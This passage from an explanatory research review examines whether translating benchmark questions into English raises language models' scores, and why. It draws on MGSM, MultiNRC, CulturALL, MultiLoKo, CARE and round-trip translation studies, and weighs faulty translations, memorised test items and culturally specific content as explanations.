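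German is different because even the reference version hardly helped. Translation errors could explain much of the German gap that the formulas attributed to "reasoning". On the full MGSM, corrected questions raised the German scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 4.0 to 4.8 points more than their English scores. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, the German question stayed in the prompt, so the model sometimes had two conflicting versions of the problem and may have followed the wrong one.

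Swahili looks quite different, because the text was mostly good enough for a model that could read it. GPT-4.1 had only the Swahili text to work from, and its translation added 56.0 of the 58.7 points. GPT-5 also solved all but 12 of the 250 original Swahili problems in MGSM (95.2 per cent), despite their faults. Even if all 12 were among the 125 that PolyMath reused, GPT-5 would have solved 90 per cent of those 125, whereas Qwen3-4B solved 29.3 per cent.

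The same argument applies to the Telugu problems that prompted this view. GPT-5 later solved 92.4 per cent of them in the same Telugu wording. Bad translation into Telugu may have lowered ChatGPT's score by a few points, but it can't account for most of the 57 points ChatGPT gained from Google Translate.

### Recall of the published English questions

GPT-5 may have learned the answers in training. The English originals of the MGSM problems had been public for years when Peter and colleagues tested the model, and they think the test is highly likely to be in some models' training data. If that data contains the English questions more often than the translations, recall will raise the English scores most and widen the gap between English and other languages.

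Translation could also improve results by helping a model recall the original English test question. Google Translate's English version is rarely identical to the original, but it may be close enough for the model to recall the answer or the method. In self-translation, a model may even reproduce the original from memory, as GPT-4 apparently did with the Tamil sentence about a British ship.

One English question with a wrong answer key gives some evidence about how much the models rely on memory. In the question, Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30 per cent more than Lylah, and both salaries rose by 40 per cent over four years. Their combined salary is then about $99,077. The answer key has $95,200, which would be right if Lylah had earned 30 per cent less than Adrien. A model that had memorised the answer should give $95,200, but most of the models gave a different answer. At least on this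 problem, they seem to have worked from the text.

Other English results are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 each missed only three of the original English questions, so each must have matched the answer key on at least 19 of the 22 questions that the researchers later changed. One problem they list as ambiguous asks how many fish two people caught, and the key counts starfish as fish. Models could match such answers by remembering them or by guessing what a school problem's writer probably meant.

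Peter and colleagues reply that the gap closed when they cleaned the data and the scoring, so the quality of the test matters whether or not the models had seen it. This is a fair point, but strong models score close to 100 per cent in every language on the corrected test, so the scores would no longer show a difference in recall.

Averaged over ten languages, Qwen3-4B scored 2.5 points higher with the reference version than with GPT-4.1's translation. This gives a rough limit for small models. Recall of the exact published wording can explain no more than about 2.5 points of Qwen3-4B's gain, although recall prompted by a close paraphrase could explain more. To limit contamination, Kang and Kim filtered out training problems that shared word sequences with PolyMath, but this could not remove anything Qwen3 had learned before they started.

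### Harder questions and the strongest models

MGSM is now too easy to separate the best models. PolyMath left models more room to improve when it appeared in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.2 on PolyMath's overall scale, which gives the hardest problems the most weight. Wang and colleagues found differences of up to 10 points between languages.

*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) extended PolyMath to 18 more languages, from Hindi and Turkish to Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. Native speakers with degrees in computer science or mathematics checked every translation. They revised fewer than 10 of the 500 problems in Hindi and all 500 in Kazakh. A gap to the high-resource languages remained across 27 reasoning models, so carefully checking the translations does not eliminate it.

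The researchers also used NLLB to translate the problems back into their original language, usually English but sometimes Russian, German or Spanish. If restoring the source were the main reason for gains from translation, this should have helped a lot, but Hämmerl and colleagues report that moving to a high-resource language brought no substantial improvement. This is only weak evidence against the third reading, because NLLB may have garbled formulas or technical terms. The setup also limited responses to about 2,000 tokens, which is very short for competition problems. Such a limit would do more harm in languages that need more tokens for the same text, which may explain part of the gap.

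The best figures for the strongest current models are on knowledge questions. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* (late 2026) gives each model's GlobalMMLU scores as a percentage of its English score.

| Model | Japanese | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.4 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
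| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

All four models scored lowest in Yoruba among the 14 other languages. The models used their highest reasoning effort. The scores exclude up to 1.7 per cent of the questions, which safety filters blocked or the models didn't answer. For Fable 5.2 in Swahili, that exclusion could be larger than the gap.

The gap was much larger about a year earlier. Anthropic reported that, on a different translation of MMLU, Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 91.1 per cent of its English score in Swahili and 79.7 per cent in Yoruba. Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved only 52.7 per cent in Yoruba. Sonnet 4.5 was also among the models whose gap nearly vanished on the corrected MGSM, where it scored 98.4 per cent in Swahili and 99.6 per cent in English. A model can therefore do school arithmetic almost equally well in two languages and still do a good deal worse on knowledge questions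 in one of them.

A gap as small as Fable 5.2's could come entirely from faulty translations. Haiku 5.5's loss of 13 per cent in Yoruba probably does not come entirely from them, because Fable 5.2 lost only 1.5 per cent on the same test. Faulty translations could still have hurt Haiku 5.5 more, because Fable 5.2, the stronger model, may have guessed what some of them meant, as most models did with the German "Thursday".

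## Whether translation helps on questions written by native speakers

A question first written in Spanish was never translated from English. If translating it into English still raises a model's score, the gain can't come from undoing damage done by an earlier translation. Questions written by native speakers are therefore the first case where the three readings make different predictions.

If models fail to process the language of a question, translation should also help with native questions, especially in the languages the models process worst. If translation removes cultural content, scores should fall, especially on questions about local life, except where the translator adds a clue. If the gain comes from using translated tests, it should disappear on native questions, and the extra translation step should slightly lower the English score. Earlier results are mixed. Translation into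 English lowered scores on the Persian stories and on the Spanish sentence pairs that Artetxe and colleagues collected, but it raised Llama-2-70B's scores on native school examinations.

Memory complicates these predictions because a model may understand a question in Spanish but recall the fact it needs only when the question is in English. Translation would then help. A model may also recall a fact only in the original language, in which case translation would hurt, and this may have happened with the Persian stories.

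### Puzzles in French, Spanish and Chinese

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released *MultiNRC* in July 2025. Native speakers wrote its 1,055 questions, 338 in French, 392 in Spanish and 325 in Chinese. Of these, 217 are about features of the language, 258 are riddles and plays on words, 319 are about culture and tradition, and 261 are mathematics questions with a local element.

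The maths questions need facts as well as arithmetic. One French example concerns a house sold *en viager*, meaning that the buyer pays a lump sum and then a monthly amount until the seller dies. The buyer pays 90,000 euros at once and 500 a month for a house worth 150,000, which gains 1 per cent in value a year. The seller was born in the year of the sixth Cannes Film Festival, and the task is to find the age she must reach for the deal to be a bad one for the buyer. A model needs the festival's date, 1953, to work out that she is 72 in 2025. The total payments overtake the value of the house in the fourteenth year, so the answer is 86.

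The cultural questions can be very local. In one, a public-safety officer in the village of Coin-sur-Seille asks whether four days of leave will cover the whole week of Good Friday. The answer is no, because Good Friday is a holiday in that part of eastern France only in places with a Protestant church, which the village presumably lacks. A model that applies only the general French rule, that Good Friday is a working day, gets the right answer by accident.

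Native speakers fluent in English wrote English versions of the 580 cultural and maths questions. They left out the other two categories because those questions no longer work when translated. For example, one Chinese riddle is about why a shallower well is better. The answer is the idiom *hǎo jǐng bù cháng*, "good times don't last", in which *jǐng* sounds like the word for a well.

The researchers tested fourteen models from 2024 and 2025, including several versions of OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the models' average accuracy in per cent. Each figure in the English column is the original score plus the reported change.

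| Questions | Number | Original language | English version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, French | 77 | 29.8 | 30.8 | +1.0 |
| Maths, Spanish | 106 | 18.7 | 37.8 | +19.1 |
| Maths, Chinese | 78 | 23.3 | 35.8 | +12.5 |
| Culture, French | 107 | 31.7 | 26.7 | −5.0 |
| Culture, Spanish | 122 | 26.2 | 29.7 | +3.5 |
| Culture, Chinese | 90 | 36.9 | 38.3 | +1.4 |

Translation raised all fourteen models' scores on the Spanish and Chinese maths questions and lowered them on the French cultural ones. The maths gains are large enough to be hard to reconcile with the view that translation helps only on tests that were themselves translated from English.

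A general weakness in Spanish or Chinese doesn't explain the maths gains well either. A model that read Spanish badly should have struggled with the cultural questions too, but asking those in English added only 3.5 points. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model from a Chinese company, gained the most on Chinese maths, at 33.3 points. It scored 51.1 per cent on the cultural questions in Chinese, well above the average, so it could evidently read the language.

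Models did not do better overall when they translated the questions themselves. *MultiNRC* reports that average accuracy fell from 31.45 to 30.38 per cent when the models had to translate each question into English and then reason in English. (The fourteen pairs of scores it lists average 29.23 and 28.02, a similar drop.) Ten of the models did worse and four did better. The biggest fall was o3-pro's, from 49.0 to 41.7.

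This result covers all four categories, including the riddles and grammar puzzles for which the human translators found no usable English version. The human translations cover only two categories, so the two results don't conflict. The models also seem to have translated and answered in a single reply, with the original question still in context, so this was a looser form of self-translation than Etxaniz and colleagues used.

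On the maths questions, English chain-of-thought left the average unchanged in French and Spanish and raised it by 1.8 points in Chinese. Reasoning in English on its own therefore produced almost none of the large gains in maths, which must come from having the question in English.

### The euro coin

The researchers think models recall the relevant facts more reliably when a maths question is in English. They illustrate this with a French question about money. Someone went out with four green banknotes and a silver coin with a golden rim, came home with 200 euros, and wants to know how much is missing. The green note is worth 100 euros and the coin 1 euro, so the person started with 401 euros and lost 201. In French, o3 mistook the coin for the 2-euro piece, which has a golden centre and a silver rim, and answered 202. In English, it identified the coin correctly and answered 201.

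o3 understood the French question. It repeated the description of the coin accurately, and its total shows that it had the right notes and subtracted correctly. It got only the coin's value wrong. Researchers who count every error that English corrects as an understanding failure would misclassify this one. The English version gives less help than the French, since it mentions neither France nor euros and "green bills" might suggest dollars.

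In the other published example, o3 had to identify which colour of a French member of parliament's sash lies nearest the collar. It incorrectly answered blue in French but correctly answered red in English. The rule is surely written down in French, so a lack of French sources probably doesn't explain the error.

Both examples come from French, where translating into English did not help much overall. At the same setting, o3 solved 39 of the 77 French maths questions in French and only 33 in English. Of all 580 translated questions, it answered 237 correctly in the original languages and 248 in English, but only 166 correctly in both. Translation therefore gained 82 questions and lost 71, a net gain of 11. Each score comes from a single attempt, so some of these changes would probably have occurred even if o3 had answered the same version twice.

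The English chain-of-thought runs also count against the researchers' explanation. A model reasoning in English could restate the coin's description in English and then recall its value. If recall were the whole problem, this should have raised the maths scores, but they hardly changed. Perhaps models retrieve facts mainly while reading the question, before they write anything. Or perhaps the human translators added something to the English that the models did not work out themselves.

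In the original languages, the models averaged 31.1 per cent on the cultural questions and 23.3 per cent on maths, so they must have known a good many of the cultural facts. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that English brought no overall gain on the cultural questions because the facts are too specific for the models to know in any language.

### Whether the test favours English

Scale AI kept a question only if at least three of five leading models failed it in its original language. The models may have failed because of the reasoning, the wording or chance. Translating a question into English keeps the reasoning but can remove the other difficulties, so models should do better on average even if English has no advantage. Paraphrasing the Spanish questions in Spanish might also have raised scores.

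The models that did the filtering did not gain most from English, as they should have if the filter were the main cause. On maths, versions of those five models gained an average of 0.0 points in French, 18.1 in Spanish and 11.8 in Chinese, while the other nine gained 1.6, 19.7 and 13.0. The filter can't explain the pattern by itself, because it was also applied to French maths and the cultural questions, where there was little or no gain. But it may have raised all the English scores by a few points. In that case, the true effect of English on the cultural questions would be a small loss, and the loss in French would be larger than 5 points.

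The translators' instructions also matter. They had to convey the logic of a question rather than its literal words, and keep it culturally grounded and solvable. In one Spanish maths question, for example, a woman in Tijuana wants to buy a fridge that costs "20 milagritos" including sales tax. The phrase is slang for 20,000 pesos, and the answer also depends on the 8 per cent tax rate that applies near the US border. A translator who wrote "20,000 pesos" would have done the first step for the model.

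The same question has a debatable answer. The monthly payment is 1,481.48 pesos, equal to the tax included in the original price, so twelve payments come to 17,777.78 pesos. The shop then refunds the tax on that total. The answer in the key is 16,355.56, which is the total minus 8 per cent. But if the total includes tax, as the original price did, 16,460.91 remains after the refund. Questions written by native speakers can also have faulty answer keys, and a fault present in both versions of a question lowers both scores.

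Translation sometimes made a question worse. One French question asks for the difference in height between Paris's emblematic monument and the country's tallest *tour habitable* (a tower that people can occupy). The answer key gives 99 metres, which matches the difference between the Eiffel Tower, at 330 metres, and the Tour First, an office building, at 231. The English version asks about the tallest "residential" tower, which would normally rule out an office building. Small changes in meaning like this may help explain why translation into English helped so little on the French questions.

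The printed Chinese and English answers to a Chinese question about Guan Yu, a third-century general, seem to disagree. The question gives his height as 9 chi and the weight of his blade as 82 jin, and asks for modern equivalents. The Chinese answer gives his height as 217 centimetres, and the English answer gives about 2.08 metres. But the Chinese answer also puts a chi at 23.1 to 23.3 centimetres, which would make 9 chi between 207.9 and 209.7 centimetres. The 217 is probably a misprint and may not be in the dataset itself. If it were in the answer key, a model that gave the right height in Chinese could be marked wrong and then appear to improve in English. The translator also made the question clearer by separating the two facts, which the Chinese runs together so that the height seems to belong to the blade.

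Comparing models gives some idea of how much the English wording helped. On the Spanish maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.5 per cent in Spanish and 42.4 in English, while o3-pro rose from 24.5 to 42.4. Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest model, rose from 6.6 to 32.1 per cent, although English did not improve its score on French maths. Many of the Spanish questions must therefore be fairly easy in English, but if they were easier for every model, Gemini should have gained more than it did. The most likely explanation is that the translators spelled out things that Gemini could work out from the Spanish and the other models could not.

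### Tests on which English lowers the score

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *CulturALL* that translating questions into English clearly lowered accuracy. Their test has 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions, written in 14 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, answered 44.48 per cent correctly in the original languages and 36.40 per cent in English, a drop of 8.08 points. Some of the questions were already in English, so the drop on the others must have been larger.

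Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.3 points from English on the 580 translated questions in *MultiNRC*, so a difference between generations of models can't explain the contrast. It probably comes from how the questions were written and translated. Lin and colleagues told question writers to leave out explicit hints that would let a model answer without cultural knowledge. The language is often the main sign of which country a question is about. A hypothetical question in Serbian about an emergency number is probably about Serbia, but in English it could be about any country. GPT-4o, which translated the questions, was told only to translate the text, while Scale AI's translators could make sure the setting stayed clear.

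Web search may have added to the loss, because an English question probably leads the model to English pages. Without search, Gemini scored 37.89 per cent in the original languages, so translation lowered its score more than removing search did. The selection of questions should have favoured English, as it did in Scale AI's test, because Lin and colleagues also judged difficulty on the original versions.

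Native speakers did not write all of the questions, though. GPT-4o drafted some from posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site, and adapted others from existing tests, including Scale AI's. Chinese volunteers who had studied Korean, Spanish or Japanese for years, but were not native speakers, worked on the questions in those languages.

*MultiLoKo* avoids several of these problems. Native speakers wrote its questions from Wikipedia passages on locally relevant topics, people translated them into English, and the questions weren't filtered to keep those that models had failed. The main results cover 250 questions in each of 30 languages. Llama 3.1 405B scored 6.4 points higher on the original questions than on the English translations, Gemini 2.0 Flash 6.1 points higher, and GPT-4o 3.1 points higher. Since the translations were human, poor machine translation can't be the only reason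 that translating questions into English lowers scores.

Weaker models were more likely to benefit from English. Mixtral 8x22B scored 2.2 points higher with the English questions, and its chat version scored 5.4 points higher. The school examinations had shown a similar pattern in Chinese. The benefit also depended on the language. On average, the models did better on the Hindi questions in English, although their scores in Hindi were reasonable.

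The scoring requires an exact match with a listed answer, which penalises models that add words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears to lose 24.2 points in English only because the scoring program couldn't parse its English answers. Formatting is less likely to explain the result for Llama 3.1 405B, because that result is for the base model, which kept to the short format.

These factual questions require little reasoning and mainly test recall. Of the questions that a model answered correctly in at least one of the two languages, even the best models got fewer than half right in both. Models seem to recall facts about a Swedish singer or a Bengali radio station more easily in one language than in the other.

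*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain from translation on similar questions. The test has 1,064 factual questions that native speakers wrote from local sources, 913 of them in languages other than English. Translation into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5. Giving the model web pages to read raised the original-language score to 25.9, and translating the question as well made no further difference (25.8).

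Chen and colleagues don't name the model or the translator for this comparison. The score of 21.1 is lower than that of any of the 21 models in their main test, so the model may have been weak, in which case we would also expect a gain based on the other tests. They found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 answers. If that count is roughly right, better documentation of the facts in English can't be the main reason English helped. The model may have learned the facts from local text but retrieved them more easily when asked in English, or it may have processed the original questions poorly.

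### The language of a question as a clue

An older study found that English usually helped, but its questions were written in English and machine-translated into the other languages. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, asked eight models about customs in China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States, such as the usual colour of a wedding dress. The questions were translated into Chinese, Hindi, Farsi and Swahili, so a lower score in Swahili, for example, may reflect a bad translation as well as the model's weakness in the language. GPT-3.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions about Kenya correctly in English and 38 per cent in Swahili. Some of the open models hardly followed instructions in Farsi or Swahili.

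The strongest model, GPT-4, did not always do better in English. It scored 89 per cent in Chinese and 85 in English on questions about China, and 51 per cent in Farsi and 44 in English on questions about Iran. It did better in English on questions about India and Kenya. Every question named the country, so the local language could not have helped by showing which country was meant.

Shen and colleagues also tested how strongly the language of a question influences which country a model chooses. They gave models statements that are true everywhere, such as that accidents can happen to anyone, and asked in which of the five countries each was most likely to be true. GPT-4 chose China 20 per cent of the time when asked in English and 73 per cent when asked in Chinese. GPT-3.5 chose Iran 19 per cent of the time in English and 71 per cent in Farsi.

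A model with this habit has an advantage on questions that don't name the country, because it will tend to assume the right one. Translation removes that advantage even if the English is correct. The loss that Lin and colleagues found is therefore consistent with the view that translation removes what a question was testing, although what disappears is the reader's location rather than the meaning of any word. A translator could often restore the location by adding "in Serbia".

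### Customs that are better documented in English

Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and sorted them into five types. Models wrote free answers, which GPT-4o compared with a human reference and rated from 1 to 10. The models generally did better in the original language than in English, especially in Chinese. The advantage was greatest for literacy questions, which deal with the language, proverbs and slang, and smaller for everyday common sense. (A minority of the questions had been in English before the researchers translated them.)

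The researchers' explanation is that people seldom write down what everyone around them knows. To test it, they asked native speakers which answers they knew without looking them up. They also searched for each question on Google, had GPT-4o rate the text of the top ten pages, and kept the highest rating. The results for the three cultures were as follows.

| Type of question | Chinese: known by locals (%) | Chinese: best page (1–10) | Arab: known by locals (%) | Arab: best page (1–10) | Japanese: known by locals (%) | Japanese: best page (1–10) |
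|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural entities, such as dishes or festivals | 50 | 5.63 | 70 | 5.87 | 17 | 3.43 |
| Opinions | 53 | 4.53 | 90 | 3.11 | 87 | 2.77 |
| Social norms | 96 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.31 | 87 | 2.63 |
| Everyday common sense | 100 | 2.90 | 90 | 2.96 | 93 | 3.00 |
| Literacy | 56 | 6.53 | 20 | 7.19 | 23 | 2.97 |

In Chinese and Arabic, web pages scored lowest on the questions that nearly every local could answer. This pattern doesn't appear in Japanese because the pages scored poorly on all the questions.

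Searching in English gave better pages for questions about common sense and social norms, while searching in the original language gave better pages for the other three types of question. One of the questions is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. People in China have no reason to explain this to each other, but a foreign student might ask about it on an English-language forum. A model trained on such text could well answer more easily when asked in English.

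How well a topic is documented in English may therefore explain part of the disagreement between the tests. Local singers, proverbs and rituals appear mostly in local-language text, so translating questions about them into English should lower scores, as it did for the stronger models in *MultiLoKo*. Old units of measurement, coins and tax rates also appear in English reference works, and a model may recall them just as easily in English. But a good web page is only indirect evidence of what was in a model's training data. The search results also can't explain why the gain was 19 points on Spanish maths and 1 point on French maths, since French coins and festivals are documented in English at least as well as Mexican ones.

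The type of question and the translator's work seem to explain that difference better. Maths questions often depend on a single unit, date or slang term, and the rest of the problem is straightforward once the English translation makes that detail clear. A question about a ritual or a local expression may be answerable only from its original wording.

The tests provide little evidence about the latest models. The most recent model known to have answered the same native questions in both languages is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and current models are much stronger. If the pattern in *MultiLoKo* continues, translating questions about local facts into English should help them even less, but no one has yet shown this.

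### Training on native speakers' judgements

If a model has cultural knowledge that it fails to use, training might help it use that knowledge in the original language. Guo and colleagues asked native speakers to rate nine models' answers to their questions from 1 to 10. They then used direct preference optimisation to train four smaller models to prefer the best-rated answer to each question over the worst. The table shows average ratings on held-out questions before and after training, all in the original language.

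| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Ratings for everyday common sense improved in most cases. Llama's rose from 3.93 to 5.56 in Chinese, and Gemma's from 5.60 to 6.55 in Arabic. Mistral started low and gained very little, and its rating on Chinese cultural entities fell from 3.03 to 2.43. Guo and colleagues conclude that a model needs some knowledge of a culture before this kind of training can help. This would make sense if the training mostly draws out knowledge a model already has, but Llama also started low and gained the most.

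The best-rated answers often came from larger models, so the training may instead have taught the smaller models new facts. It may also have taught them a style that GPT-4o rates highly. Training Llama on UltraFeedback, a general set of preferences translated into Arabic, raised its Arabic rating to 3.88, about the same as with the cultural data (3.87). In Chinese, the cultural data led to a higher rating than UltraFeedback (4.89 against 4.16), so its content seems to have mattered there.

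The trained models also improved on most of the outside cultural tests, though not on the Arabic questions in *INCLUDE*. The table only has ratings for questions in the original language, so it doesn't show whether training changed the gap between those questions and their English versions.

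## Which comparisons can tell the explanations apart

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly in direct inference and 760 after translation. It could, for example, have corrected 60 wrong answers and kept all its right ones, or corrected 160 and got 100 wrong that it had previously got right. If it kept all its right answers, translation probably removed nothing it needed. If it lost 100, some of those questions may have depended on the original wording.

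The six-point rise is also less certain when losses offset some of the gains. Its standard error is about 0.8 points with 60 gains and no losses, but about 1.6 points with 160 gains and 100 losses.

Even a full count of gains and losses needs a baseline from repeated runs, which the count for o3 on MultiNRC lacked. If repeating the direct run turned 80 wrong answers right and 80 right answers wrong, most of the 100 losses after translation could be variation between runs.

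### Gains and losses by question

Some of the most useful counts come from *No One Fits All* (2026), in which Wu, Wei and colleagues wanted to predict for each question whether a model should translate it. They tested DeepSeek-v3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B in ten languages with two prompts. The native prompt gave the instructions in the language of the question. The translating prompt told the model to translate the question into English and solve it in the same reply, with the original still in its context. They then trained a small classifier to choose between the two answers, using only questions that one prompt got right and the other got wrong.

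Their results include the score from choosing the better prompt for each question. Subtracting the translating prompt's score from this gives the share of questions that only the native prompt got right. The table shows some of DeepSeek's results, as percentages of all questions.

| Test | Language | Only native prompt right | Only translating prompt right | Net gain from translating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
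| GlobalMMLU (knowledge) | Chinese | 4.5 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| GlobalMMLU | German | 5.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| GlobalMMLU | Swahili | 6.1 | 13.6 | 7.5 |
| GlobalMMLU | Yoruba | 11.2 | 33.8 | 22.6 |
| XQuAD (reading) | Hindi | 7.3 | 6.2 | −1.1 |
| mCSQA (common sense, hard set) | Chinese | 8.6 | 9.2 | 0.6 |
| mCSQA (hard set) | German | 7.2 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| XCOPA (cause and effect) | Chinese | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
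| XCOPA | Swahili | 5.2 | 9.6 | 4.4 |

In Chinese, the two prompts scored within a point of each other on every test, but their results differed on 8.6 per cent of the GlobalMMLU questions and 17.8 per cent of the mCSQA questions. DeepSeek solved only 36.8 per cent of the Chinese mCSQA questions with at least one of the prompts, and it solved almost half of those with just one. The gains and losses were nearly equal, so they could be mostly chance, but Wu and colleagues did not repeat either prompt to check.

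The Yoruba losses are weaker evidence of harm than they appear, because the model scored only 39.0 per cent there with the native prompt, on questions with four options. A model that knew 19 per cent of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same, so about half of the correct answers may have been lucky. Losing a lucky guess on a second attempt is not evidence about translation. The original question also stayed in the prompt, so the model could still read whatever its English version left out.

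Korean is missing from the table because its result is probably spurious. The model got 53.4 per cent of the Korean GlobalMMLU questions right with the translating prompt but wrong with the native one, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that it saw little Korean in training. But in their separate comparison of six prompts, the native prompt scored 36.7 per cent in Korean, while another prompt written entirely in Korean scored 77.6. English instructions with an untranslated Korean question scored 86.6, the same as translating. The model could evidently read Korean, so something about the native prompt must have failed.

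In the other nine languages, English instructions alone worked almost as well as translating the question. The average score was 79.7 per cent with the native prompt, 83.4 with English instructions and an untranslated question, and 83.7 with translation. Even in Yoruba, English instructions raised the score from 45.2 to 64.4, and translation gave 64.0. (Wu and colleagues label these scores as Llama's, but they are much closer to their other results for DeepSeek.) Nearly all of the gain therefore came from changing the language of the instructions, and probably of the reasoning, so it is hard to attribute the gain to better understanding of the question.

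The classifier scored 82.3 per cent on GlobalMMLU, only slightly above the 81.7 for always translating and well below the roughly 87.5 for a perfect choice. It may have lacked the information it needed, or many of the disagreements may have been too random to predict.

GlobalMMLU labels culturally sensitive questions, so it can also be used to check whether translation removes cultural content. If it does, translation should help those questions less than the rest. With Korean excluded, translation raised the average score by 5.1 points on culturally sensitive questions and 3.4 on the rest. This is weak evidence, though, because the questions were translated from English and mostly don't concern the culture of the language they were translated into.

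Wu and colleagues also compared DeepSeek's translations with the original English questions. If translating helped by restoring the original wording, the gain should be largest where the translation is closest to the original. Instead, DeepSeek gained 14.2 points on the tenth of GlobalMMLU questions with the least similar translations, compared with 9.3 points overall. But many of the poor translations are from low-resource languages, which also gain the most, so a fair test would have to compare questions within one language.

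### Estimating the losses with round-trip translation

Counts of gains and losses show how much changed, but not why. Artetxe and colleagues tried to separate the causes with round-trip translation, which translates a text into another language and back. They used XLM-R and its English-only counterpart, RoBERTa, both of which have to be trained on a task before they can do it.

The researchers made three versions of the training text and the test: the original English (E), a machine translation into another language (F), and a machine translation of F back into English (R). Below, A(E, R) means XLM-R's accuracy after training on E and testing on R, and A₁ is the same measure for RoBERTa.

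Information lost in translation: I = ½[A(E, E) − A(R, R)]

Distribution shift: D = ½[A(R, R) − A(E, R)]

Weak representation of English: S = A₁(E, E) − A(E, E)

Weak representation of the other language: L = A(E, E) − A(F, F) − I

Misalignment between the languages: M = A(F, F) − A(E, F) − D

In the formula for I, both scores come from a model trained and tested on the same kind of text, so an unfamiliar style shouldn't lower either one, and the difference should reflect content lost in translation. In the formula for D, the test stays the same and only the training text changes, which isolates the drop in accuracy when the model hasn't trained on translated text. "Representation" means how well the model encodes a language internally, judged by its accuracy after training.

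Here is an invented example with Swahili as the other language. RoBERTa scores 90 per cent in English and XLM-R scores 86. XLM-R's other scores are A(R, R) = 82, A(E, R) = 79, A(F, F) = 77 and A(E, F) = 74. Then:

- I = ½(86 − 82) = 2
- D = ½(82 − 79) = 1.5
- S = 90 − 86 = 4
- L = 86 − 77 − 2 = 7
- M = 77 − 74 − 1.5 = 1.5

The five parts add up to 16 points, the gap between RoBERTa's 90 in English and XLM-R's 74 in Swahili. The largest part is weak representation of Swahili.

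The halves in the first two formulas are correct only if both translation steps do equal harm. Suppose translating into Swahili accounts for three of the four points of lost information, and translating back accounts for one. Then L falls from 7 to 6, and the loss from translating a Swahili question into English falls from 2 points to 1. Translation into a low-resource language is usually harder than translation out of it, so the assumption of equal harm is least plausible where the gap is widest. The steps can also interact, because the second translation may undo a fault in the first, as when an English phrase translated too literally into Spanish is turned back into the original English.

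Artetxe and colleagues made these estimates for six tasks and 15 languages. Translation lowered scores most on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, because of its technical terms and short answer options that are hard to translate without context. It had little effect on XStoryCloze, which uses short, simple stories. In general, lost information mattered more than the shift in style, which was largest on XNLI. Weak representation lowered scores a lot on the stories and science questions, especially in low-resource languages, but hardly at all on judging how favourable Amazon reviews were. Misalignment was a relatively small problem in most tasks.

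Another of their experiments shows that a low translate-test score does not always mean that translation lost content. RoBERTa scored 79.9 per cent on XNLI after NLLB had translated the test into English. When the researchers added round-trip translated text to its training data, it scored 85.2 per cent on the same translations, so they must have already contained the information needed for the extra correct answers. The same change raised the score from 57.6 to 58.8 per cent on the Amazon reviews, which customers had written in their own languages.

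Poor processing of the language accounted for a large part of XLM-R's gap on tasks that need knowledge or common sense. But the method starts from English tests, so it can't show what happens to questions originally written in other languages. Artetxe and colleagues note that comparing the original and translated versions of a benchmark would require both kinds of data. The method also requires retraining the model on each version of the text, so researchers who study a model through prompts can usually compare only its scores on the original and round-trip tests.

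### An audit of Chinese test questions

In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) compared models' answers to original English questions with their answers to the same questions back-translated from Chinese. They sampled 228 questions from OpenAI's Chinese translation of MMLU and 100 from Belebele, a reading test. A DeepSeek model translated the Chinese back into English, and three OpenAI models answered both English versions. They dropped back-translations that shared too little wording with the original English.

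The round trip lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.1 to 4.4. Without gpt-5.4-mini, which gave no usable answer to more than a tenth of the MMLU questions, the loss was 1.5 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 3.9. Translation errors and awkward English may account for some of the loss, so any advantage from the original wording seems to have been small, although dropping the least similar back-translations probably reduced the loss.

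The results for single models are too uncertain to show much. On the MMLU questions, gpt-4o-mini scored 67.4 per cent in Chinese, 74.2 on the round-trip English and 74.6 on the original English, so almost all of its gain appeared with the round-trip version. GPT-4o scored 78.4, 78.9 and 81.8, so most of its gain appeared only with the original. (The Chinese scores include some questions that the researchers later dropped.) If both patterns were confirmed, they would favour different explanations for different models.

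Only 209 questions remained in the English comparison. Between the two English versions, gpt-4o-mini lost 11 correct answers and gained 10. When a tenth of the answers change like this, a researcher needs about 2,000 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of two percentage points.

The audit also found two items whose Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions. A gain from using the English reference version of such an item is not evidence about how well the model handles Chinese.

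Lin and colleagues then compared the translated MMLU questions with 545 native Chinese exam questions from INCLUDE. The three OpenAI models scored about the same on both sets. Two Chinese models, deepseek-chat and qwen-max, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points higher on the native questions, while a third, glm-4.5, scored slightly lower. The translated wording may have lowered the first two models' scores, or they may know more about Chinese regional exams. The two sets contain different questions, so the scores can't separate these possibilities.

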